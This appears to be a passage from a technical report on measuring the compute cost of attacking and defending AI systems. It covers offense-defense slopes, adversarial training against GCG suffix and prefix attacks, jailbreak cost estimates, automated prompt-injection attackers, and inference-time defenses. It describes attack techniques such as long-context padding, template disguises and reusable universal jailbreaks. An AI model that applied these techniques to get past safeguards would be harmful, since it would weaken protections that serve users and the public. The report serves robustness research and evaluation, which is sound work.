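A compute ratio describes one attack on one version of a victim model. It doesn't show how much more compute the attacker will need if the defender doubles the compute used to resist attacks. To measure that, researchers have to attack the same model at increasing levels of defensive compute.

### Reading the slope

The method starts by fixing a success rate, such as 2% of inputs. Researchers then measure the attack compute, A, that reaches this rate after each amount of defense compute, D, and plot A against D on logarithmic scales. If the points lie close to a straight line, then

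A = k × D^s

where s is the offense-defense slope and k sets the height of the line. When D rises by 1%, the attacker has to raise A by about s per cent to keep the same success rate. Two points give a rough estimate:

s = log(A₂ ÷ A₁) ÷ log(D₂ ÷ D₁)

Suppose a developer raises defense compute from 10^-5 to 10^-3 of pretraining compute, and the attack compute needed per input rises from 10^-8 to 10^-7. Defense compute has grown 100-fold and attack compute 10-fold, so the log-log slope is 0.5. At that slope, doubling defense compute multiplies the attack compute needed by only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. The table gives other cases (own calculations).

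| Slope | Attack compute needed when defense doubles | When defense grows 100 times | Attack ÷ defense after that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 3.2 times | Falls to 3% of its old value |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 10 times | Falls to a tenth |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1,000 times | Rises tenfold |

If the slope is below 1 and both sides double their compute, the attacker ends up with more than it needs and succeeds more often.

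The offense-defense slope s depends on a, the slope of the attack curves for undefended models. Suppose defense lowers the odds of success in proportion to D^-g. The odds are then proportional to c^a × D^-g, where c is attack compute, and they stay constant if c grows as D^(g/a). So s = g ÷ a, and a shallower attack curve helps the defender. In this simple model, s is the same at every success rate. If defense also flattens the attack curve, s will be higher at a 50% target than at 2% (own calculation), so a published slope should be reported with its success rate.

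### Adversarial training of language models

Howe and colleagues measured these lines by adversarially training Pythia classifiers of all sizes and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round they ran an attack, usually GCG, on 200 training examples and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, at most 800 from the pool and the rest from a set of 20,000 ordinary examples, and saved a copy. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, they favoured recent attacks and those that fooled the model most. They increased GCG from 8 steps per example to 64 over the course of training, because a model soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength.

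The defense compute includes both the training and the search for attacks to train on. For 200-token texts, the search takes between 83% and 99% of a round's compute at 8 steps, depending on whether the software stores intermediate results, and about 98% or more at 64 steps (own calculation, assuming one pass over the 1,000 examples). Most of the defender's compute therefore goes on attacking its own model, as it did in the Go arms race. Howe and colleagues suggest that searching the model's internal activations instead of its input text would be more efficient and could change the slopes in the defender's favour. If the search used a tenth of the compute in every round, the line would move to the left without changing its slope. At a slope of 0.5, the attacker would still need 3.2 times as much compute as before against the same amount of defense compute (own calculation).

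On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. The models also resisted a GCG attack with 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training.

To draw the lines, the researchers estimated the compute needed for a 2% success rate on a single input. GCG runs in whole steps, and its success rate after a step is rarely exactly 2%, so they interpolated between steps. They describe the slopes on Spam only as below 1 for every model size, so the 0.5 used here is an illustration.

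A 2% target makes individual points noisy. The researchers tested on 500 inputs, so 2% is about ten successes, and the true rate could be from 1.1% to 3.6%. If success is roughly proportional to compute at this level, each point could be off by a factor of up to 1.8. An error that large at one end of a hundredfold range of defense compute would change the slope by 0.13 (own calculations).

The interpolation can also bias the slope in either direction. If no inputs fail before the first step and 8% fail after it, the method records a quarter of a step, although an attacker can't run less than a full one. This makes weakly defended models look too easy to attack and the slope too steep. The method also returns no value if the attack never makes 2% of inputs fail, so the most robust versions of a model would be missing and the slope would look too shallow (the author's own inference).

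### Fewer examples, more FLOPs

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more FLOPs to reach a given level of robustness. Large and small models improved at similar rates. A large model that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

In Canale's preregistered reanalysis of the Pythia data, the defense compute needed to bring attack success under 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the defense compute but ten times the pretraining compute, so defense compute relative to pretraining compute falls to about 40% of its former level (own calculation).

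Canale cautions that the training recipe varied with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. The number of GCG steps rose from 8 to 64 for both, so by the second round the largest model was training on attacks of about 30 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 10 (own calculation). Larger models may have needed fewer examples partly because their examples were harder.

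### Attacks the defender did not train on

A defender rarely knows which attack will come. Howe and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on attacks that differed from those in training.

Models of every size trained against GCG also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack, with no sign of a plateau. Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, was less useful. It lowered the small models' failure rate against GCG from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. The researchers suspect that learning to detect an odd suffix is enough to help a small model, while a larger one already does better than that and needs harder examples.

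When GCG inserted the attack tokens 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size resisted reliably. The prefix test used a single random seed because it takes so much compute.

Offense-defense slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. Suppose the slope is zero for a prefix attack, so that more training on suffixes doesn't increase the compute the attacker needs. Each step still takes about 14 times as much compute as a step of a suffix attack on a 200-token text, because the attacker can't reuse stored results. If the slope for suffix attacks is 0.5, the compute they need also rises 14-fold once defense compute has grown about 200-fold. After that, putting the tokens at the front takes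 less compute, and further training on suffixes doesn't help the defender (own calculation, assuming that both attacks start out equally effective per step).

### Slope and level

The slope describes how attack compute changes as the defender uses more compute, but an attack can require very little compute whatever the slope. The comparison also depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to attack, since the defender does adversarial training once and the attacker uses more compute for every input.

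A defense that runs 60 rounds on the smallest Pythia, with 200-token texts and stored results, would use roughly 10^-3 of pretraining compute (own calculation). If an attack uses 10^-7 per input, attacking 10,000 inputs takes as much compute as the defense. At a 2% success rate, each success takes 50 attempts on average, or 5 × 10^-6 of pretraining compute. An attacker who needs one success can therefore expect to use 1/200 of the defense's compute, while one who needs a thousand can expect to use five times the defense's compute.

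The factor of 50 assumes that the attacker keeps to the compute budget that gives a 2% success rate. If the attack curve has a slope a of 2, using seven times as much compute per input raises the success rate to 50% and lowers the compute per success from 50 times the original budget to 14 times (own calculation).

Attacks can still take little compute relative to the defense when the slope is above 1. With a slope of 2 and the same starting figures, defense compute would have to grow 10,000-fold, to ten times pretraining compute, before attacking one input took as much compute as the defense. Defense also remains useful at a slope of 0.5, where increasing its compute a hundredfold multiplies the compute needed for every attack by ten (own calculations).

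Some defenses also require extra compute for every input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies models that use extra inference compute to follow an instruction to ignore the attacker's text. With this instruction in the prompt, an attacker needed many more iterations to break an already robust model. Because the defense also runs on harmless queries, its total compute grows with the number of users, and a single plot of A against D no longer captures it.

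### Whether defense wins in the long run

Although every slope was below 1, Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually have the advantage. They argue that the slope for any one model matters less than how the lines shift as models grow and receive more adversarial training. If the lines keep moving up and to the left, attackers will need more compute and defenders less, until attacking takes more compute than defending.

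Part of the shift comes from the choice of unit. Suppose a model ten times larger were no more robust, so that after the same number of training rounds, an attacker needed the same number of steps. Both sides would use ten times as many FLOPs. On a chart in FLOPs with a slope of 0.5, the larger model's line would be 3.2 times higher only because each pass takes more compute. On a chart in fractions of pretraining compute, the two lines would coincide (own calculation). The researchers plotted both versions, and the one in fractions is the better test of whether larger models gain more from adversarial training. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise found that size alone didn't reliably make a model more robust.

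Canale's exponent supports the direction of the argument. If the attack to be resisted has the same number of steps at every model size, its compute grows in proportion to N, while the defense needed grows only as N^0.60. The ratio of attack to defense compute therefore grows as N^0.40, or 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in model size. This growth is slow compared with the initial gap. Starting from 10^-7 per input for attack and 10^-3 for defense, the model would have to be ten billion times larger before attacking one input took as much compute as the defense. With the exponents at the two ends of Canale's interval, the factor is about eight million or 10^18 (own calculations). An attacker who targets 10,000 inputs already uses as much compute as the defense, so a claim that attack takes more compute than defense means little without the number of inputs.

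The data stop at 11.6 billion parameters, and the exponent may not hold for larger models. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, fits to small models underestimate how fast it will grow in larger ones, because the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates. The proof doesn't apply if some kinds of failure level off or disappear at scale, which would make small-model fits too pessimistic.

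The extrapolation also leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain a larger model. If a defender trains a larger model just for its robustness, all of that extra pretraining counts as defense compute, and it would far exceed the adversarial training. Developers usually build larger models for other reasons, so the omission is defensible. But a more capable model is also a more attractive target, as Howe and colleagues point out, and attackers may be willing to spend more on it.

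Finally, the lines describe only one attack method. Training on suffix attacks did not teach models of any size to resist prefix attacks, so the shift in the suffix lines matters little if attackers can always find an untested position or format.

### Why the balance may change with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out when growing investment on both sides should help the attacker and when it should help the defender. They start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Their first measure, the ratio-for-success, is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a fixed level of success. This is the inverse of attack compute divided by defense compute, so it rises with D exactly when the offense-defense slope is below 1. They call a rising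 ratio offensive scaling and a falling ratio defensive scaling.

One of their examples is a search for software flaws. A system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find a random set, in proportion to their effort. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

for investments up to N. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five and none when both find all ten. The table shows what the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw. The figures are the author's own calculations from the formula, and the slope in the last column is D ÷ (N − D).

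| Flaws the defender finds | Effort the attacker needs | Defender's effort ÷ attacker's | Offense-defense slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The slope starts near zero, passes 1 when the defender has found half the flaws, and then climbs steeply. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it in ground invasions too, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

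They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A fully defended point must stop nearly every attack on it. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. The attacker must be able to find gaps at some lower level of investment. And overall success must depend on success at the individual points. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Each interceptor may miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a wall of missiles because they would get in each other's way. Doubling the missiles on both sides then doubles the expected number of hits.

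On this account, slopes for language models could be below 1 now and rise above 1 later. That depends on whether a defender can cover every kind of attack. The prefix result clearly shows a gap in coverage, and in Go the attackers found a new variant after every round of defense. The flaw-finding model also assumes a fixed set of flaws, but a newly trained model may have new ones (the author's own inference).

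A defender's spending can also work against it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can degrade the defenses already in place, so they have more to gain from a larger defense. It compares what one more unit of investment achieves for each side, and this comparison can shift in the attacker's favour as the defender spends more. The measure depends on both slope and level. With a slope of 0.5 and the figures of 10^-3 and 10^-7, one more FLOP per input helps the attacker 20,000 times as much as one more FLOP of training helps the defender (own calculation).

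These theories concern what spending could achieve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders will eventually have the advantage in cybersecurity only if companies actually invest in defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can mean several things, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are to carry out, and suggests that asking which side it favours may not be very useful. Measuring the slope at a stated success rate avoids some of this ambiguity but covers only compute.

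### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers had already studied how adversarial training scales for image classifiers, but varied only the defender's compute. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly, and robustness is the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 such models for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, with training compute varying by a factor of about 100. Among the best models at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as FLOPs^0.01. At that rate, raising accuracy by a tenth, say from 60% to 66%, takes about 14,000 times as much compute. The published exponent is rounded, so the true factor could be anywhere between about 600 and 190 million (own calculations).

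Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that earlier methods had divided their compute badly between model size and data. With better choices, they matched the previous record using 20% less training compute, then raised the record from 71% to 74% with a larger run of more than 10^21 FLOPs. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, roughly a billion times the compute of their best model.

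Humans also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some no longer looked like their original class. A model marked wrong on such a picture may have classified it correctly. The same problem could distort a slope measured at a 2% success rate, since a few inputs whose correct answer had changed would account for most of the successes. Howe and colleagues ruled this out by design for two of their tasks and checked a random sample by hand for the others.

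Neither image study gives an offense-defense slope, because both tested their models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and didn't measure how much more compute an attacker would need to keep succeeding. Extra training that adds only one point of accuracy could still greatly increase the compute a successful attack needs, and these experiments wouldn't show it.

### Training both sides at large scale

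OpenAI has since trained an attacker and its victims together on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. During training, it attacked a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, so its compute ratio against GPT-5.5 is above 1 if we count the compute used to train those weights, as we did for Go (own calculation).

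Both sides gained from the extra compute. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking any given version of the defender. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a scenario based on a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison. GPT-5.6 also resisted more than half of the attacks in every category left out of its training, and up to 89% in some. Its robustness transferred better than what Howe and colleagues saw with prefixes, although the models and attacks are too different for a direct comparison.

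The low success rate comes from GPT-Red, which had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks, but had not trained against that model. In Go, defended programs also beat the adversaries they had trained on, but then lost to newly trained ones. A fair test of GPT-5.6 would continue GPT-Red's training against it and record the compute needed to reach a fixed success rate.

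Wallace and colleagues measured how success rises with the attacker's effort, counted in queries to the victim or in tokens. On ten tasks that involved stealing data, an ordinary GPT-5.5 progressed about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Training therefore increased what the attacker gained from further inference compute. Calculating an offense-defense slope would require the same curves for several versions of one defender, with both sides' compute in FLOPs. The study doesn't report those figures, so it doesn't show whether slopes stay below 1 in models of this size.

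## Choosing between the ratio and other measures of cost

The Go studies measured attacks in GPU-days, Howe and colleagues used fractions of pretraining compute, and OpenAI counted GPT-Red's queries and tokens. An attack can score low on one of these measures and high on another, so the right measure depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Matching the unit to the question

The compute ratio is useful to a developer who wants to know whether robustness is keeping pace with training compute. Suppose a new model takes ten times as much training compute as the last one, and an attack on it takes three times as many FLOPs. The ratio has fallen to 30% of its old value, so robustness has grown more slowly than training compute. An attacker has no reason to care about the ratio and only needs to know whether they have enough compute for the new attack.

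Whether an attacker can afford an attack depends on its absolute cost, in FLOPs or in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this cost in dollars. It comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation whose staff worked on both the Go and the Pythia studies. FAR.AI's testers tried to jailbreak four leading models, meaning to get them to answer requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks that their developers had trained them to refuse. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly all such requests) below an estimated $14,000. They jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. As with the failed Go attacks, the $14,000 isn't a true lower bound, because someone with a better method might pay less. Making these estimates doesn't require knowing the victims' training compute, which developers often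 keep secret.

A provider that wants to detect an attack or block it with a rate limit should count queries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. A provider could easily spot that much traffic from one account. But an attacker who has the victim's weights can run a gradient attack on a private copy and send the provider only the finished prompt.

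Query counts and compute can also diverge when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) padded harmful requests with long, harmless text on the same subject, which raised the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 24% to 59%. With a large enough compute budget, a few long prompts worked better than many short ones. One prompt of 20,000 tokens takes about as much compute to read as a hundred prompts of 200 tokens (own calculation), but it counts as a single query. A query limit would therefore stop only the short prompts, unlike a token limit, which would treat both attacks alike.

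Expert hours are the best guide to who can carry out an attack. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, into answering certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In 2026, the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star.

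These times vary widely with the provider and the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Developers have concentrated their defenses on a subset of misuse requests, and the team needs only about ten minutes for some others. The time also depends on the attacker. A jailbreak that takes a specialist team with its own software six hours could take a beginner months, or almost no time if the beginner finds it posted online.

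### Measuring jailbreaks in FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues worked out the most detailed way of measuring jailbreaks by absolute compute. In each trial, an attack gets up to ten attempts at one harmful request. After every attempt, a judge (another language model, with 8 billion parameters) decides whether the victim's answer was unsafe, and the trial stops at the first unsafe answer. For a budget of λ attempts, they calculate two numbers:

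risk(λ) = share of trials that succeed within λ attempts

cost(λ) = average FLOPs used per trial, up to the first success or attempt λ

Plotting risk against compute as λ grows gives a risk-compute curve. A steep curve means the attacker succeeds often with little compute.

One of the paper's two summaries of each curve is compute to 50% risk, the average compute used at the smallest tested budget that breaks the victim in at least half the trials. The average includes failed trials, so at exactly 50% risk the attacker uses twice that amount per success (own calculation). If ten attempts aren't enough to reach 50%, the paper records the value as infinite, although an eleventh attempt might have been enough.

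The other summary, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the highest average cost. It can distinguish two attacks that both fall short of 50%. As written, the formula gives the average height of the curve, which has no unit, but the paper reports the results in risk per trillion FLOPs. The published values are therefore safest for comparisons within the study.

The study covers ten models and three attacks. The gradient attack runs one step of GCG before each attempt. The rewriting attack uses a helper model with 7 billion parameters to rephrase the request after each refusal. The template attack disguises the request with one of eight prewritten templates, chosen at random.

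One set of results covers a single model, Tulu 3, through its training. Its developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR). The table gives compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), on a benchmark of 200 harmful requests.

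| Training stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack | Template success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| SFT | Not reached | Not reached | 52 | 50% |
| DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 | 67% |
| RLVR | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |

The model was hardest to break after the first round of fine-tuning, and later stages undid some of the benefit. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that pass-or-fail rewards may have made the model less likely to refuse. A compute ratio would add nothing here because all four versions share the same pretraining, so dividing by pretraining compute leaves their order and the relative gaps between them unchanged.

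Training aimed directly at safety had mixed effects. A safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B took more compute to break than the original with the rewriting attack (45 TFLOPs against 31) and slightly more with templates (25 against 21). The safety-trained version did worse against the gradient attack, reaching 50% risk at 189 TFLOPs, while the original never reached it. The safety training had used natural-language attacks, and a gradient attack finds strings that look nothing like them. The compute needed to break the safety-trained model with templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime among those that needed the least.

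All of these attacks take little compute. The study's gradient runs took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds (own calculations). Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should raise the cost of an attack until it deters realistic attackers, but three GPU-minutes won't deter them. The differences between these models are useful for studying how training affects robustness, but of little use for judging which models would be safe to release.

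### Converting the figures into ratios

Across three Qwen2.5 Instruct models, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest with the gradient attack, but only 2.8-fold with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. The increases were almost the same on a second benchmark, 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold, although the two benchmarks share some requests.

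The second column below gives pretraining compute, based on token estimates from Howe and colleagues (18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others). The last three columns give compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, with its ratio to pretraining compute in brackets. The pretraining figures and ratios are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Pretraining FLOPs | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
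|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5.4 × 10^22 | 20.0 (3.7 × 10^-10) | 15.5 (2.9 × 10^-10) | 8.2 (1.5 × 10^-10) |
| 3B | 1.9 × 10^23 | 173.7 (9.2 × 10^-10) | 33.9 (1.8 × 10^-10) | 13.4 (0.7 × 10^-10) |
| 7B | 4.4 × 10^23 | 399.7 (9.1 × 10^-10) | 38.9 (0.9 × 10^-10) | 22.8 (0.5 × 10^-10) |

Pretraining compute grows about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. The ratio for the gradient attack therefore rises only 2.4-fold, with all of the increase between the 0.5B and 3B models, and the ratio for templates falls to about a third. These changes depend partly on the guess about how many tokens each model was trained on. If all three had been trained on the same number of tokens, the gradient ratio would have risen 1.4-fold and the template ratio would have fallen to a fifth (own calculations).

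Robustness to templates appears to be falling behind investment only because these totals include the judge's share.

The paper gives the judge's input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, but these lengths are probably in characters. If they were tokens, one call to the judge would take about 32 TFLOPs at two FLOPs per parameter per token (own calculation), more than the total compute reported for any template attack on the Qwen2.5 models. The researchers cut the judge's input to 2,500 characters plus instructions, and at about four characters per token, 2,000 characters is 500 tokens, or 8 TFLOPs. The gradient attack's prompt lengths, given as 80 to 120 tokens, are probably in characters too. If they were tokens, a single step against the Tulu 3 base model would take at least 168 TFLOPs, but the reported total is 59. If they are characters, a step takes about 50 to 70 TFLOPs, including the judge (own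 calculations).

On this reading, the judge accounts for about 99% of the template attack's compute against the smallest model and 90% against the largest. The judge has 8 billion parameters regardless of the victim's size, so it adds a nearly fixed amount of compute to each attempt and hides most of the difference between victims. The table shows the results without the judge. All the figures are the author's own estimates, worked backwards from the published totals.

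| Change from 0.5B to 7B | Gradient attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per trial | 1.8 to 7.3 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Reported FLOPs, with the judge | 20 times | 2.8 times |
| FLOPs without the judge | About 60 times | About 35 times |
| Ratio with the judge | 2.4 times | 0.34 times |
| Ratio without the judge | About 7 times | About 4 times |

If the judge's compute is left out, the template ratio rises instead of falling. Increasing model size still helps more against the gradient attack, but the gap is much narrower than 20 versus 2.8. The success rates after ten attempts are a simpler check because they don't depend on how compute is counted. They fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and from 99% to 94% for templates, so templates remain the more serious threat to the largest model.

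Whether to count the judge depends on the attacker. A program that attacks thousands of requests unattended needs some way to recognise success, and the rewriting attack uses the judge's verdict to plan its next attempt. Someone trying templates by hand can read the answer instead. Reporting the judge's compute separately would let readers decide whether to include it. The formula also leaves out the compute the victim uses to read the prompt, which could matter for long templates.

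### The cost of finding an attack and of reusing it

All the ratios so far describe what it took to find an attack. Once found, many attacks can be used again for far less. If finding an attack takes F units of compute, each use takes u, and attackers use it n times, then:

average cost per use = F ÷ n + u

A gradient attack tailored to one request is used once (n = 1), so nearly all the compute goes into finding it. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, can be reused. A team may need hours and thousands of queries to find one, but each use afterwards takes a single query. In Go, the cyclic adversary played about a million games in training. At the same compute per game, it would have to play roughly another million before using it had taken as much compute as finding it (own calculation).

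People can use the Go attack without the adversary program. Wang and colleagues report that Kellin Pelrine learned the original attack from game records and later copied the attacks on the defended programs. With the original attack, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Some of these wins came after Pelrine gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

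The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. A person who understood the idea could adapt it to a different opponent. The adversary's win rates may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since one win takes about 16 games on average against Leela Zero and 29 against ELF (own calculation). They would be too low for an attacker with only one chance.

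A ratio for these transfers is easy to misread. Discovering the adversary took about 8% as much compute as training ELF (own calculation). The figure for KataGo is higher, at 14%, even though the attack nearly always works on KataGo and nearly always fails on ELF.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer between language models in a similar way. They optimised suffixes on an open model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed system. They identify the open model as Qwen2.5-0.5B in their results but as a Tulu 3 model in their description of the method. If it was the 0.5B model, each optimisation step took about a sixteenth of the compute it would have taken on the target (own calculation). The success rate levelled off at 15% of requests in one benchmark and 6% in the other. Further steps on the small model mostly failed to break the remaining requests, so an attacker gains less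 from persisting here than in Go.

Pretraining the open model took about a billion times as much compute as the attack (own calculation), but the attacker got the model for free, just as the Go attackers got KataGo's early networks. Counting that pretraining as part of the attack would make the ratio a measure of what other people had published.

Discovery cost matters most to a defender who can fix each weakness soon after someone finds it, because the attacker then has to search again. If a fix takes months or the weights are already public, attackers can spread the discovery cost over many uses, so the cost of reuse matters more.

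### Defenders who spend compute at inference

A training ratio leaves out the compute a defender uses when the model answers. In Go, having the victim search more per move lowered some adversaries' win rates without changing their ratios. Language-model developers can similarly use more compute per answer with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how longer reasoning affected the robustness of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training the models against the attacks. In the main experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For any fixed amount of attacker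 effort, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions.

The results were similar when the attacker hid instructions in a web page. They were much worse for harmful requests, where an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame this on unclear rules more than weak defenses. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for related information that the model's policy allowed, but the grader still counted the answer as a breach.

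The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

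Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With 20 successes per level, the averages are uncertain by about a fifth either way. That difference is therefore only just convincing, and the middle three levels are indistinguishable (own calculation).

Attempts are a better measure than FLOPs in this experiment. If the victim writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, each attempt takes roughly ten times as much compute, and the attack's compute ratio rises by the same factor even if the attacker needs no more attempts (own calculation). When the attack goes through a provider's service, the provider's machines run the victim model, and the attacker pays whatever the provider charges.

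Harmless queries get the extra reasoning too, so for a model pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens, 1,000 more tokens per query would use as much compute as pretraining after about 32 billion queries (own calculation). But unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers, so it would be unfair to count all of that compute as defense.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* is partly a reply to these results. It points out that longer reasoning did little against altered images. A version of o1 that can read images still failed on 39% of them at the highest level of compute shown, down from 46%. The attacker had designed the images to fool a different model, so the attack wasn't especially strong. According to the paper, a model can use extra compute to follow a safety instruction only if it can already make sense of the attacked input, which usually requires adversarial training.

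To test this, the researchers took three related models that had received no, some or a lot of adversarial training. An attacker with full access to the weights altered an image to make the model produce an insult, while a written instruction told the model to ignore any text in the image. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the target text. After 300 steps, the loss for the most heavily trained model was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The instruction made almost no difference for the model with some adversarial training, and the model with none produced the insult anyway. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap for the most heavily trained model is far larger than the variation between runs.

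The two papers don't fully agree about gradient attacks. Zaremba and colleagues also ran a gradient attack, which adjusted the numbers that represent words inside the model. Longer reasoning helped the model resist it on nearly every task, though a strong enough version still succeeded often. Their attacks were on text and the reply's main experiments were on images, which may explain some of the difference. If the reply is right, inference compute and adversarial training can't simply be added to give a total for defense, because the benefit of each depends on how much of the other the model has had.

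The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can see it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust too, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could read it, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. They add that hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because attackers can sometimes extract it or exploit the tools a model uses while it reasons.

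An attacker may also be able to reduce the compute the defender uses. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview resisted the prompt much better. A provider could watch for unusually short reasoning. This attack is a reason for anyone measuring robustness to record how much compute the victim actually used, not just the setting the researchers chose.

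### A reporting checklist

*Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations of language models, lists several faults that also distort cost figures. Researchers mix attacks that get one try with attacks that get many, use different judges, and normalise their results inconsistently. A report on the cost of an attack should include the following:

- The exact version of the victim, any defenses around it, and the inference compute it actually used per move or answer.
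- The attacker's access, including whether the attacker could see the victim's reasoning.
- The definition of success, the success rate, the number of trials and the number of attempts allowed in each. If an attack fell short of its target, give the largest budget tested.
- Attack compute in FLOPs, with separate figures for the victim, any helper model and the judge, and the token counts behind them.
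- The compute used for discovery, including failed runs and any earlier adversary the attack started from, and separately the cost of each later use.
- The number of queries and tokens sent to the victim, and the hours that people spent, with a note on their expertise.
- The victim's training compute, how the researchers estimated it, which training stages it covers and how far off it could be.
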